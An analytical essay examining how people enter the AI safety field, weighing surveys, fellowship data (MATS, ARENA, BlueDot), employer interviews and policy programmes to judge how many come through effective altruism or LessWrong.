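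A proper test would use employers and training programmes, rather than LessWrong, to find people who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023. Researchers would ask them what made them start, and when, before mentioning the post. They would ask the same questions of people who entered a year earlier and a year later. Application forms from the time would be better still, because applicants filled them in before they could forget or revise their reasons.

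The dates matter because the post was not the only possible influence. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and in the spring of 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for *Time* that reached far more people than LessWrong does. Habryka attributes the site's peak in activity in 2023 largely to ChatGPT, that article and another of Yudkowsky's posts, "A List of Lethalities". If Wentworth is right, the number of people who cite "Death With Dignity" should jump in the spring of 2022, well before ChatGPT.

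### Since 2023

Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published a third survey. In March 2026 Bergal mentioned only the 2020 and 2023 surveys, and she warned readers not to treat the 2023 survey as up to date, because it mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. Her impression is that many more people came into AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that it is now more common to come across AI safety directly.

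Lightcone asked for money again at the end of 2025 and reprinted the 2023 figures. Habryka suggested multiplying his old estimates for LessWrong by about 1.5, because the site had almost twice as many visitors in 2025 as in earlier years and about 65 per cent more visits. This assumes that the number of recruits increases with traffic. Some of the new visitors came because a chatbot had recommended the site as a place to talk about AI, and Habryka had no figures on how many of them went on to work in the field.

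## Where training programmes and career services find their people

Many newcomers take a course, win a fellowship or get careers advice after reading about AI safety and before getting a job in it. An introductory course covers the main arguments in a few weeks. A research fellowship pays someone to work under an experienced researcher, usually for about three months. These programmes have application forms and often survey their alumni, so they could record where people came from better than almost anyone, but they mostly publish how much participants learned and where they went next.

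The share of people who come through effective altruism or LessWrong also depends on the stage at which they are counted. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fellowship, and 300 of them heard of it through one of these communities. The fellowship admits 50 people, 30 of them from that group. A year later, 20 of the 50 have jobs in AI safety, including 15 from the group. The two communities then account for 30 per cent of applicants, 60 per cent of fellows and 75 per cent of hires. If the fellowship reported only where its applicants came from, readers could not tell that most of the people it sent into the field came through the two communities.

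A programme can also hide an earlier route. One of those 15 might have read LessWrong since school, but her employer would record only that she came from the fellowship.

### The 80,000 Hours user survey

80,000 Hours asked its users in 2022 what had influenced their careers and summarised the results for CEA. Sixty-one per cent named 80,000 Hours as the most influential of the organisations and resources connected with effective altruism. Seven per cent named CEA, but 59 per cent said CEA had also influenced their career plans.

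A survey of an organisation's own users will favour that organisation, because people it never reached have no chance to answer. 80,000 Hours made this bias worse by promoting the survey three times in its newsletter, twice on its podcast and in a banner on its website. It also emailed everyone it had advised and everyone who, according to staff records, had said it helped them get a job. Team leaders wrote personally to people their programmes had affected. 80,000 Hours made some effort to counter the bias by emailing some applicants it had turned down for advice and buying advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

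In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, only 20 per cent of respondents named 80,000 Hours unprompted, even though each could name four influences, whereas the users in 2022 chose only one.

Of the 2022 respondents, 61 per cent had already heard of effective altruism when they came across 80,000 Hours. The same share named 80,000 Hours as most influential, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 22 per cent of respondents must have known of the movement first and named 80,000 Hours as most influential. Among the rest, 5 per cent of all respondents had learned of effective altruism through a local or university group and 4 per cent through LessWrong. Another 14 per cent chose "Other", which often meant a newspaper article, Peter Singer, or a YouTube video or newsletter that 80,000 Hours had sponsored.

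The survey is less informative about how people found 80,000 Hours itself. Twelve per cent had heard of it from a blog or website connected with effective altruism, and 8 per cent from a local group, but many people missed the question, possibly because of a software fault. Only 59 per cent of respondents counted AI safety and policy among the world's most pressing problems, so many of them would probably never work in the field.

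### How courses and fellowships find applicants

BlueDot Impact runs online introductory courses on AI safety. It began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, and its first AI safety course, in 2022, had 400 participants. More than 10,000 people have now taken its courses, so it probably reaches many with no connection to effective altruism, but they still have to find it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes, quotes Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the AI safety course, as writing in 2024 that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic".

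As with the EA Survey, the results of surveys of course-takers depend on where the organisers post the link. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* uses 61 people's answers to a survey about the course, then called AGI Safety Fundamentals. The organisers had announced that survey on LessWrong. The post also uses an early 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, a small organisation that helped newcomers. One of its organisers commented that, judging by when the answers arrived, about half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety.

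The bootcamp ARENA teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety over four or five weeks in London. In its report on the autumn 2025 cohort, ARENA says it advertised in "relatively narrow channels", including the 80,000 Hours job board, its own mailing list and Slack groups for people in AI safety. It did this to reach people who already knew something about the subject. ARENA's intake is therefore a poor guide to how people first hear of AI safety, though it could be a good guide to what they did next if ARENA published the information from its application forms.

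MATS, the research fellowship that Ryan Kidd directs, tried to reach further for its summer 2023 cohort by advertising on Twitter and getting a mention on Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels. Before applications closed, it had not yet seen a large influx from either, and it had also put more effort into AI safety student groups. MATS relied on the AI safety community to reach experienced researchers but doubted that the community was doing enough. That doubt seems justified. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed close to 100 AI researchers in the early 2020s, and only 39 per cent had heard of AI alignment.

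One programme can also lead to another. Before the winter of 2023–24, MATS told prospective applicants that its ideal candidate knew as much about AI safety as someone who had finished the alignment course of AI Safety Fundamentals, the programme Bernardi ran at BlueDot. It also encouraged others to apply. Someone who followed this guidance by taking the course and then got into MATS would have at least two programmes on her record before any employer saw it, and her route into the field would also include whatever led her to the first.

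AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme that started in 2018, is the oldest of the 17 in Thomas-Walters's audit and the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd suggested that the camp was this open because it was struggling to raise money. The assessors cautioned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who seem to have entered the field because of it might have done so anyway.

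The CFAR and MIRI workshops came before most of these programmes. Respondents credited CFAR in 2020, but that doesn't show how they came to attend. Presumably many already read LessWrong.

### Who gets a place

The most detailed figures on selection come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 unsigned analyses of MATS's application data, published on a separate website from its main one. Much of the text looks machine-written, and some of it contradicts the tables beside it. For instance, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that the proportion of applicants whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree has grown, but its table shows a fall from 44 to 35 per cent. The tables are probably more reliable than the text, though the last column of this one adds up to only 75 per cent.

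MATS received 429 applications for winter 2023–24 and about 2,200 for summer 2026. The number of places only roughly doubled, from 63 to about 120, so the acceptance rate fell from 15 per cent to between 5 and 6. When a programme is this selective, its fellows can differ a great deal from its applicants.

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS used language models to screen and score applications. About 600 people reached the last stage and then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. One question asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides applicants into fifths by this score.

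| Fifth of applicants, by match with the reference ordering | Applicants | Ranked by at least one mentor | Number ranked, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 449 | 3.8% | 17 |
| Second | 438 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Third | 440 | 8.4% | 37 |
| Fourth | 449 | 10.5% | 47 |
| Highest | 423 | 15.1% | 64 |

The highest-scoring fifth made up 19 per cent of applicants but about 34 per cent of those whom mentors ranked, while the lowest-scoring fifth fell from 20 per cent to 9 per cent. Selection therefore shifted the group towards people who thought about AI risk in the way MATS expected. Readers of LessWrong or of effective altruist writing on AI may well be over-represented among them, because they have had more practice with the arguments. But the analysis does not connect the scores with where applicants learned to think that way, and the high scorers may have been stronger candidates in other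 respects. The score predicted much less within the last stage.

Whether applicants were ranked had almost nothing to do with how many kinds of AI safety activity they had been involved in. If one picks a ranked and an unranked applicant at random, the ranked one had the higher count about 52 or 53 per cent of the time and the higher score on risks about 65 per cent of the time. The same application form also asked how long people had been engaged with AI safety, and 1,235 of the 2,203 applicants gave an answer that software could read as a length of time. At least half therefore seem to have had some involvement before they applied.

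MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 applicants, about 26 per cent of the total, had applied to an earlier cohort. For them, whatever most recently prompted an application, such as an advertisement, would be a misleading answer to how they heard of the programme.

Among the kinds of referee, someone at an AI safety organisation was the strongest predictor that mentors would rank an applicant. This favours people who already have contacts in the field, whichever community introduced them.

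### Where participants go afterwards

The table compares the main published figures. A dash means that none of the sources discussed here gives the figure, though it may have been published elsewhere. The table leaves out AI Safety Camp and the CFAR and MIRI workshops, which would have dashes in every column.

| Programme | Applications | Places or participants | How they heard of it | Earlier ties | Work afterwards |
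|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | – | – | – |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 | – | 26% of applicants had applied before | Too early |
| ARENA, spring 2025 | about 350 | 33 places, 28 took part | – | 8 participants were already alignment researchers | 8 had job or research offers, mostly from before the course |
| ARENA, autumn 2025 | about 280 | 31 places, 27 took part | – | 1 participant was already an alignment researcher | 4 had offers |
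| BlueDot Impact, all courses | – | over 10,000 | – | – | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 users | – | – | 12% through a blog or website, 8% through a local group | 61% already knew of effective altruism | – |

A programme can get credit for jobs its participants found before they joined if it counts all its alumni who work in AI safety. Eight of the 28 participants in ARENA's spring 2025 cohort finished with confirmed offers of full-time work in technical AI safety, counting doctoral places. According to ARENA's report, most of the eight had their offers before they started and took the course to get better at the work.

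BlueDot's figure is also hard to interpret because Thomas-Walters could not find a definition of an impactful role, the number of graduates the percentage was based on, or the method used. Only two of the programmes she audited gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims about jobs.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* provides the broadest evidence on fellows. He collected LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes that he thought could lead straight to a job. Some of the programmes are in policy or journalism, and about a third of the fellows are from MATS.

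Eighty of them, or 12.4 per cent, had done another AI safety fellowship beforehand. Clay takes this to mean that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence of programmes. That could be right, but, as he acknowledges, people are less likely to list the less competitive programmes on LinkedIn. Counting only fellowships also misses other earlier contact, so someone who had organised a university AI safety group and read LessWrong for five years would count as new. The share with some earlier contact is therefore at least 12.4 per cent, and probably several times larger.

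Clay's data also show which programmes people tend to do last. Of the MATS fellows, 15.1 per cent had done a fellowship before and 6.9 per cent did one after. For ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, the figures were 9.5 and 20.2 per cent. Thirteen people did both MATS and SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs students with mentors, while nine did MATS and AI Safety Camp and seven did MATS and ARENA. An employer who looks only at the most recent programme on a CV will therefore credit MATS for some people whom smaller programmes brought in.

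Clay estimated that about 80 per cent of the alumni were still working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of which jobs counted, and calls it directional. Several readers were surprised it was so high. People who have left the field have less reason to keep a fellowship on their profile, which would push the figure up. MATS also reports 80 per cent for its alumni from before 2025, but in an advertisement for its next cohort.

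A separate MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 had 123 self-selected respondents. A table breaks down the answers of 106 of them by cohort. Adding up its rows gives about 95 per cent at AI safety organisations and about 80 per cent at leading AI companies. The second figure conflicts with Clay's finding that most alumni in the field work for nonprofits, and the accompanying text gives lower numbers for safety organisations than the table does. Employers were probably misclassified in the analysis.

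### How employers choose

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) reports a survey that 80,000 Hours ran a few months before September 2025. The 38 respondents ran what 80,000 Hours considered top organisations working to make advanced AI go well. Several said that, except in technical research, talented people or people with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about AI for many jobs from a BlueDot course or a fellowship. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience was usually enough.

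The employers also recommended startups for learning to work fast, and urged applicants to publish their work. Barnes suggests conferences such as EA Global for meeting employers. Employers found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. None of these requires a history in either community. But the survey covers what employers wanted in new hires, not where their current staff came from, and 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask.

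MATS asked similar questions in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work, and MATS published his impressions. The organisations had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they tried to hire people who needed little supervision. When judging candidates, they most trusted their own experience of working with the person, or the word of a colleague who had done so. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors tend to praise all their students.

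Fellowships give a known researcher about three months to watch a newcomer, who leaves with a reference that employers trust. In the alumni survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A mentor's reference may help the fellow get a job at an organisation whose staff mentor the next cohort or recommend people for it. Programmes and employers can reinforce each other in this way without intending to favour people from effective altruism or LessWrong.

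The loop works best for researchers, since most of the fellowships in Clay's data focus on research. It works less well for operations staff, and the employers Barnes describes struggled to find chiefs of staff, among others. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who estimated that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 while the field was short of experienced operators, grantmakers and senior mentors. If so, a study that traced the workforce through fellowships would include many junior researchers and few of the people who run the organisations.

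Teichman's interviewees said that large AI companies mostly use their existing engineers, who already know the systems, to fill jobs building safety measures into products. Engineers who make this move would not appear in any fellowship's records, and may have had no contact with effective altruism or the rationality community.

### Whether people would have arrived anyway

A programme has brought someone into the field only if that person would not have entered it otherwise. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison between its participants and the applicants it rejected. Those that address the question ask participants whether they would have entered the field anyway.

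In the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked its scholars what they would most likely have been doing otherwise. Twenty-four per cent said they would have done alignment research on their own, and 13 per cent said they would have done it with a mentor. If each scholar gave one answer, more than a third expected to be doing similar work that winter anyway. Another 21 per cent expected to be working on something else at a technology company. In an earlier MATS survey, 35 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues, about a similar figure, that people this motivated are the most likely to have found another way into the field.

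She proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. Many programmes score their applicants and have far more of them than places. People just above and just below the cut-off should be about equally able, so any later difference is probably due to the programme. Suppose that after 18 months 12 of the 20 people just above the line work in AI safety, and nine of the 20 just below do. The programme could advertise that 60 per cent of these participants went into the field, but it would have added three people, or 15 percentage points. Much of the information is on LinkedIn, though the programmes would need consent or another legal basis for using old scores.

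Kidd replied that MATS aims mainly to get good people into the field sooner, and that a fellowship can be worth funding even if its fellows would have entered it later anyway. Another reader had suggested choosing fellows by lottery. Kidd opposed this because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. Thomas-Walters answered that her design needs no lottery. She agreed that most cohorts are too small to study separately and would have to be pooled.

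A member of the bootcamp ML4Good raised the separate concern that most of a programme's value may come from its three best participants, who are never near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters thinks that outstanding applicants are the most likely to have found a job in AI safety without help. Her proposal would estimate how much a programme adds for people near the cut-off, which may differ from what it adds for everyone else.

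Even when a programme brings in someone new, the employer might otherwise have hired another person just as good. To find out, Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else was on the final shortlist and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. Asking the new employee at the same time where she first came across the ideas would connect the job to the start of her route, not just to the last programme she attended.

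## Working researchers' ties to the two communities, and people who came by other routes

Programmes and funders have asked many newcomers how they got started, but few surveys cover people already working in the field. No published survey seems to have taken a random sample of staff from a list of employers and asked about their ties to effective altruism or the rationality community. The closest surveys recruited through the two communities, so they mostly missed people with no connection to either.

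### Surveys of alignment researchers

In 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company, surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists who were not doing technical alignment work. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports about 125 responses from the researchers and about 250 from the effective altruists. Nearly all respondents had seen a post on LessWrong or the EA Forum. For each eligible respondent, the company promised $40 to an organisation the respondent chose. Researchers were eligible if they had a current grant for alignment work, and effective altruists if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

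The donations came to $10,280, enough for 257 people, of whom 93 had answered the alignment survey and 164 the effective altruism survey. Presumably, about a quarter of the alignment researchers and a third of the effective altruists did not meet AE Studio's own definition. The company kept them in the results after finding that stricter criteria did not change the main findings.

The alignment researchers who responded do seem to be part of the workforce. About 80 per cent had funding for their work, about 75 per cent had been doing it for more than a year, and 18 per cent led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. At least one respondent came from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and Carnegie Mellon University. But one reader, who had given up on the survey partway through, expected the respondents to be more junior than the label "alignment researcher" suggests,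 because busy people would not finish a long survey from a company they barely knew. AE Studio replied with the figures on funding and experience, and said the survey took about 15 minutes. The reader could still be right, since a student on a first research grant and a team leader at Anthropic both count as funded.

Recruitment is a bigger problem for estimating ties to the communities, as it was for the EA Survey. Even if every alignment researcher in the sample had said they belonged to one of the communities, that would be little evidence of the share in the whole field.

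AE Studio did not report a figure for membership. The form included an optional question about how the typical alignment researcher differs from a layperson, an ordinary researcher or "the typical EA/rationalist type". Respondents mentioned scientific training, practical work with AI systems, and ambition. This hints that some of them saw alignment researchers as a separate group, but AE Studio had a language model summarise the answers and did not count how many people gave each one. The anonymised data are public, so anyone can filter the sample, but it would still exclude people who never saw the link.

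The two groups also differed in their values. Effective altruists scored higher on compassion and agreeableness, while alignment researchers valued personal liberty more. About 80 per cent of the effective altruists were politically progressive, compared with 55 per cent of the researchers. Most alignment researchers could still be effective altruists, because the second survey was meant for effective altruists outside technical alignment, and those who worked on alignment belonged in the first. Even if both groups consisted largely of effective altruists, they could differ in this way because they do different work. When a reader asked about the overlap, AE Studio agreed that it was unavoidable.

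The same design affects the result that surprised AE Studio most. The effective altruists expected their community to rate AI risk and existential risk as its most promising causes, but they rated global health and animal welfare higher. On a five-point scale, the average prediction was 4.43 and the average rating was 3.84. Leaving out people who work on alignment naturally lowers the enthusiasm for AI risk that a survey finds.

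In about 2022, a careers project interviewed eleven AI safety researchers and posted the results on the EA Forum. All eleven were at least familiar with effective altruism or rationality, and most were active in one or both. Three said that *Superintelligence* had been especially important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of writing by 80,000 Hours. The interviewer warned that the eleven were not a random sample. Even with a random sample of that size, the result would be consistent with almost a quarter of all AI safety researchers knowing neither community.

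Being familiar with a community also doesn't mean that someone entered the field through it. Vael Gates, one of the eleven, began a neuroscience doctorate at Berkeley in 2016 and became interested in computational models of thinking. This led Gates to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's research group, and only then to effective altruism, rationality and AI safety. Ondrej Bajgar, another of the eleven, read the Wait But Why article on AI as a student and went to work on machine learning at IBM. At the big conferences he gradually became worried that the technology was moving quickly while few people thought about its long-term effects, and he later joined FHI. University research did much to bring Gates into the field, as did an industry job for Bajgar.

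### AI researchers who have not met the ideas

According to *Interviews*, Gates then interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, most of whom had nothing to do with safety. Gates chose 92 at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and five on recommendation. The interviews are one of the few sources in this area that did not recruit people through a link posted in a community's own forum.

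Of the AI researchers interviewed, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety in some form. In the fuller analysis, 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment, compared with 39 per cent in an early talk. In a comment under *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that most had not thought much about the future beyond the next 50 years.

Some of them might nevertheless have joined the field. Of the 55 researchers who said whether they would work on alignment, 13 (24 per cent) were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested often had other priorities, or thought they were too far from the forefront of research to help. The proportion interested is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the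 arguments.

When Gates contacted the researchers again five to six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. If one of them later took a job in AI safety, their training and professional contacts would all have come from academic machine learning, but the person who first made the case to them would have had links to both effective altruism and the rationality community.

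Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to rate their knowledge of eight terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. The table shows six of the terms, the last two from ordinary machine learning.

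| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | – |
| Markov random fields | 41% | – |

Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's name for the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as not being switched off. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Regular readers of LessWrong know both ideas, so familiarity with them is a reasonable test of whether someone has spent time with the rationality community's writing.

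The abstract of Field's paper mistakenly reports that only 21 per cent of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 per cent or so must have known a little about it, so at least 37 per cent had heard of it. Some of the remaining 63 per cent had also heard the term but knew nothing more.

Not knowing a term is also weak evidence about a person's contact with the field. Forty-three per cent of the experts had little or no knowledge of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, but that does not mean they had never encountered machine learning. Still, the experts who responded were probably better informed about safety than most of their colleagues, since the response rate was low and people who already cared about the subject had more reason to answer.

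Seventy-seven per cent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51 per cent thought that advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Many of them therefore accepted part of the argument for worrying about AI without knowing the terms effective altruists and rationalists use for it. By 2025 an AI researcher could have become worried through the news, a colleague or her own work.

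People who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that others overstate the risks (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but it is just as plausible that worry about the risks leads people to read more about the subject.

The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship ERA, where Field was a fellow himself, so it can't show how many safety researchers have ties to the communities. The field is small enough that even a tiny proportion of outside machine learning researchers could change its make-up. If 10,000 of them had never dealt with either community and 3 per cent moved into safety, that would add 300 people, half of McAleese's 2025 estimate of the entire technical workforce.

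### Universities and AI companies

AI safety has only recently become respectable in computer science departments. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics thought alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. She says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among students. Transformer is a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, so the article is unusual in criticising a network that includes its own funder.

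Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students' demand for supervisors had pushed some language-processing researchers to take up mechanistic interpretability. These academics already had their own careers and methods, and some complained that the new arrivals from AI safety kept rediscovering existing techniques. A history of how effective altruism built the field would probably leave out most of these academics and their students, though a count of people who work on interpretability would include them.

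Funding makes it harder to identify people who entered the field through academia. American government funders have shown little interest in alignment, according to Transformer, so most organisations turn to donors with ties to effective altruism. Since January 2024 Coefficient Giving alone has granted more than $205 million for work on advanced AI, some of it to universities and individual researchers. A professor who came to the subject independently might accept such a grant, and anyone who treated the grant as a sign of community membership would count her as an effective altruist solely because of her funding.

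The nonprofits hire more from within. METR, which tests the abilities of leading AI models, has staff who previously worked at Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another funder with ties to effective altruism. Its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose people for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Hiring this way tends to keep a small field small, even if no employer cares what applicants think about effective altruism. But the article gives only examples, not the proportion of staff at METR or any other organisation who came this way.

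One reader's comment under the Transformer article disputed how closed the field is, saying that most MATS fellows publish at a main academic conference. If so, their work reaches people like Field's respondents, some of whom may join the field as a result.

Researchers who study the field from outside have emphasised its common culture. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Several of the co-authors worked with Ahmed at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where the group also studied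 how alignment researchers work.

Ahmed and colleagues open with an invented computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job at a company building language models. They say this approximates a real path, and several researchers in the 2022 interviews and in Bergal's stories had similar careers. Their study is qualitative, and they don't estimate how many people followed the path. They also deliberately leave out parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers who concentrate on harms that AI already causes. Two of the four activities, the forums and the careers advice, are largely the communities' own creations, so a study that starts there will find people who share the communities' ideas. The study is good evidence that this culture exists and is influential, but not that everyone who works on AI safety belongs to it.

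Companies are the least documented of the large employers, since nobody seems to have published a survey of how their safety staff first became interested in safety. They move their own engineers into product safety and also supply people to the nonprofits. Jacob Hilton, for example, worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 on reinforcement learning (training models by reward) and now runs the Alignment Research Center.

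### Government, security policy and biosecurity

The Horizon Fellowship is the best-documented way into American AI policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded around 2022, trains people with technical expertise and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, most of the early fellows had backgrounds in AI and biotechnology.

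Longterm Wiki's entry *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) quotes Horizon's review of 2025 as saying that its programmes had helped more than 150 people move into technology policy over three years. That is a large number compared with the 500 people McAleese counted in AI policy, governance and advocacy organisations, but Horizon's total also covers biotechnology and other subjects. McAleese also counted only organisations devoted to AI safety, which excludes congressional offices.

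Horizon looks for fellows inside and outside the communities. A notice for the 2026 fellowship appeared on the EA Forum. Binghamton University's careers office later posted Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which invites people from diverse professions and mentions past fellows who were engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors. Horizon doesn't seem to have published figures on which notices its successful applicants saw.

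Horizon's funding and founders tie it closely to effective altruism. The *Washington Examiner*'s *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023. A co-founder and the senior director for programmes had worked at a Georgetown University think tank founded by Jason Matheny, a prominent figure in effective altruism who later ran the RAND Corporation.

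The fellows seem to be more varied. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that they held a wide range of views on effective altruism and that some were sceptical of it. Some have published essays criticising the idea that AI could cause an apocalypse. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for their beliefs, and it had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. The source's account rests on socialising with fellows, and Horizon had an interest in denying the newspaper's suggestion that it was spreading one movement's ideas. The published essays are stronger evidence. An estimate based on who paid for the fellowship would count nearly all of the fellows as products of effective altruism, including a good many whom an estimate based on beliefs would exclude.

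Some newer programmes recruit from groups with hardly any members in either community. In 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service ran a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. Many participants in earlier workshops went on to other programmes, including FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, according to Horizon's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026). Only four of the alignment researchers and two of the effective altruists in AE Studio's survey called themselves conservatives. If the fellowship attracts conservatives, as its name suggests, few of them are likely to have come from either community.

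TechCongress, an older programme, has no obvious connection to existential risk. Its *Where They're Serving* lists the 2026 class, the sixteenth, as 15 technologists with backgrounds such as defence technology, data science and climate resilience. They serve in offices that deal with AI alongside privacy, cybersecurity and energy. Most of them would not count as part of the existential-risk workforce under any strict definition, but one who spent two years on AI legislation and then joined an AI policy nonprofit would have entered it through Congress.

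There is less evidence about the government institutes that test AI systems. No survey of staff at Britain's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, seems to be public. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of safety in late 2025, has career ties to both communities, according to AI Watch's list of his affiliations. But he is only one senior appointee, and the engineers and civil servants under him may have come by other routes.

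There is even less evidence on biosecurity, the other large part of the existential-risk workforce. Horizon also places fellows in biosecurity, including at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. One Horizon fellow, a data scientist, worked at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security on whether export controls could reduce risks that combine AI and biology. Governments had experts on biological weapons and epidemics long before effective altruism existed, so the share of biosecurity staff who came through the two communities is probably lower than in AI safety, at least if the count includes people in government and public health.

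### Journalism and the public debate

Since 2023 some people have also come to the subject through the news. John Sherman had worked in television and video production in Baltimore for decades and knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes how he came to lead the AI Risk Network and founded a nonprofit that tells the public about the danger. The Center for AI Safety hired him to direct its public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later because of remarks he had made on a podcast.

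Sherman's case is hard to classify. His first contact was an essay by the founder of LessWrong, published in a mass-market magazine. A survey would count him under the rationality community if it coded the author, but under the magazine if it coded the place of publication. He could have read the essay without knowing that LessWrong existed, and his skills came from television. Anyone who says that recruits like him "came through" the rationality community means that its ideas reached them, not that they were ever part of it.

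New programmes support this route. The Frame Fellowship is an eight-week course for people who make videos and other content about AI safety, and the Tarbell fellowship trains journalists. Michaël Trazzi, a former Frame fellow, organised a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, and Nate Soares of MIRI spoke, so the public campaign involves some of the same people as the older community. Most protesters are presumably unpaid and so outside the workforce, but a few, like Sherman, turn their interest into a job.

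*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted from March 2023 to February 2024. According to Transformer, one of their main complaints was that the community had been too insular. This suggests that outsiders were still rare in the circles these experts moved in, although the experts were describing their own colleagues and may not have noticed safety teams elsewhere.

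### The dispute over the most important jobs

Even if outsiders are numerous, effective altruists might still hold most of the most important jobs. Members of the movement debated this on the EA Forum in September 2025, in the comments on Arden Koehler's *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025). Koehler directs the website of 80,000 Hours. She was writing for herself, but said her view helps shape the web team's strategy.

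She argued that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI turn out well, so people in the field must be able to keep rethinking their plans. She also expected AI to raise unfamiliar moral questions, such as whether AI systems should have rights, in an industry full of money, politics and hype. She thought effective altruism was better suited to these conditions than the alternatives, because it is openly moral and its projects are always open to revision. In her view, rationalists are flexible and care about AI, but focus more on reasoning well than on doing good.

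She also described a third group, the AI safety community "distinct from EA / rationalism", which includes alignment researchers at universities and companies and people in AI governance. She found this group more professional but less inclined to return to first principles. Her case doesn't depend on effective altruists making up a large share of the field, and could be stronger if their share were falling.

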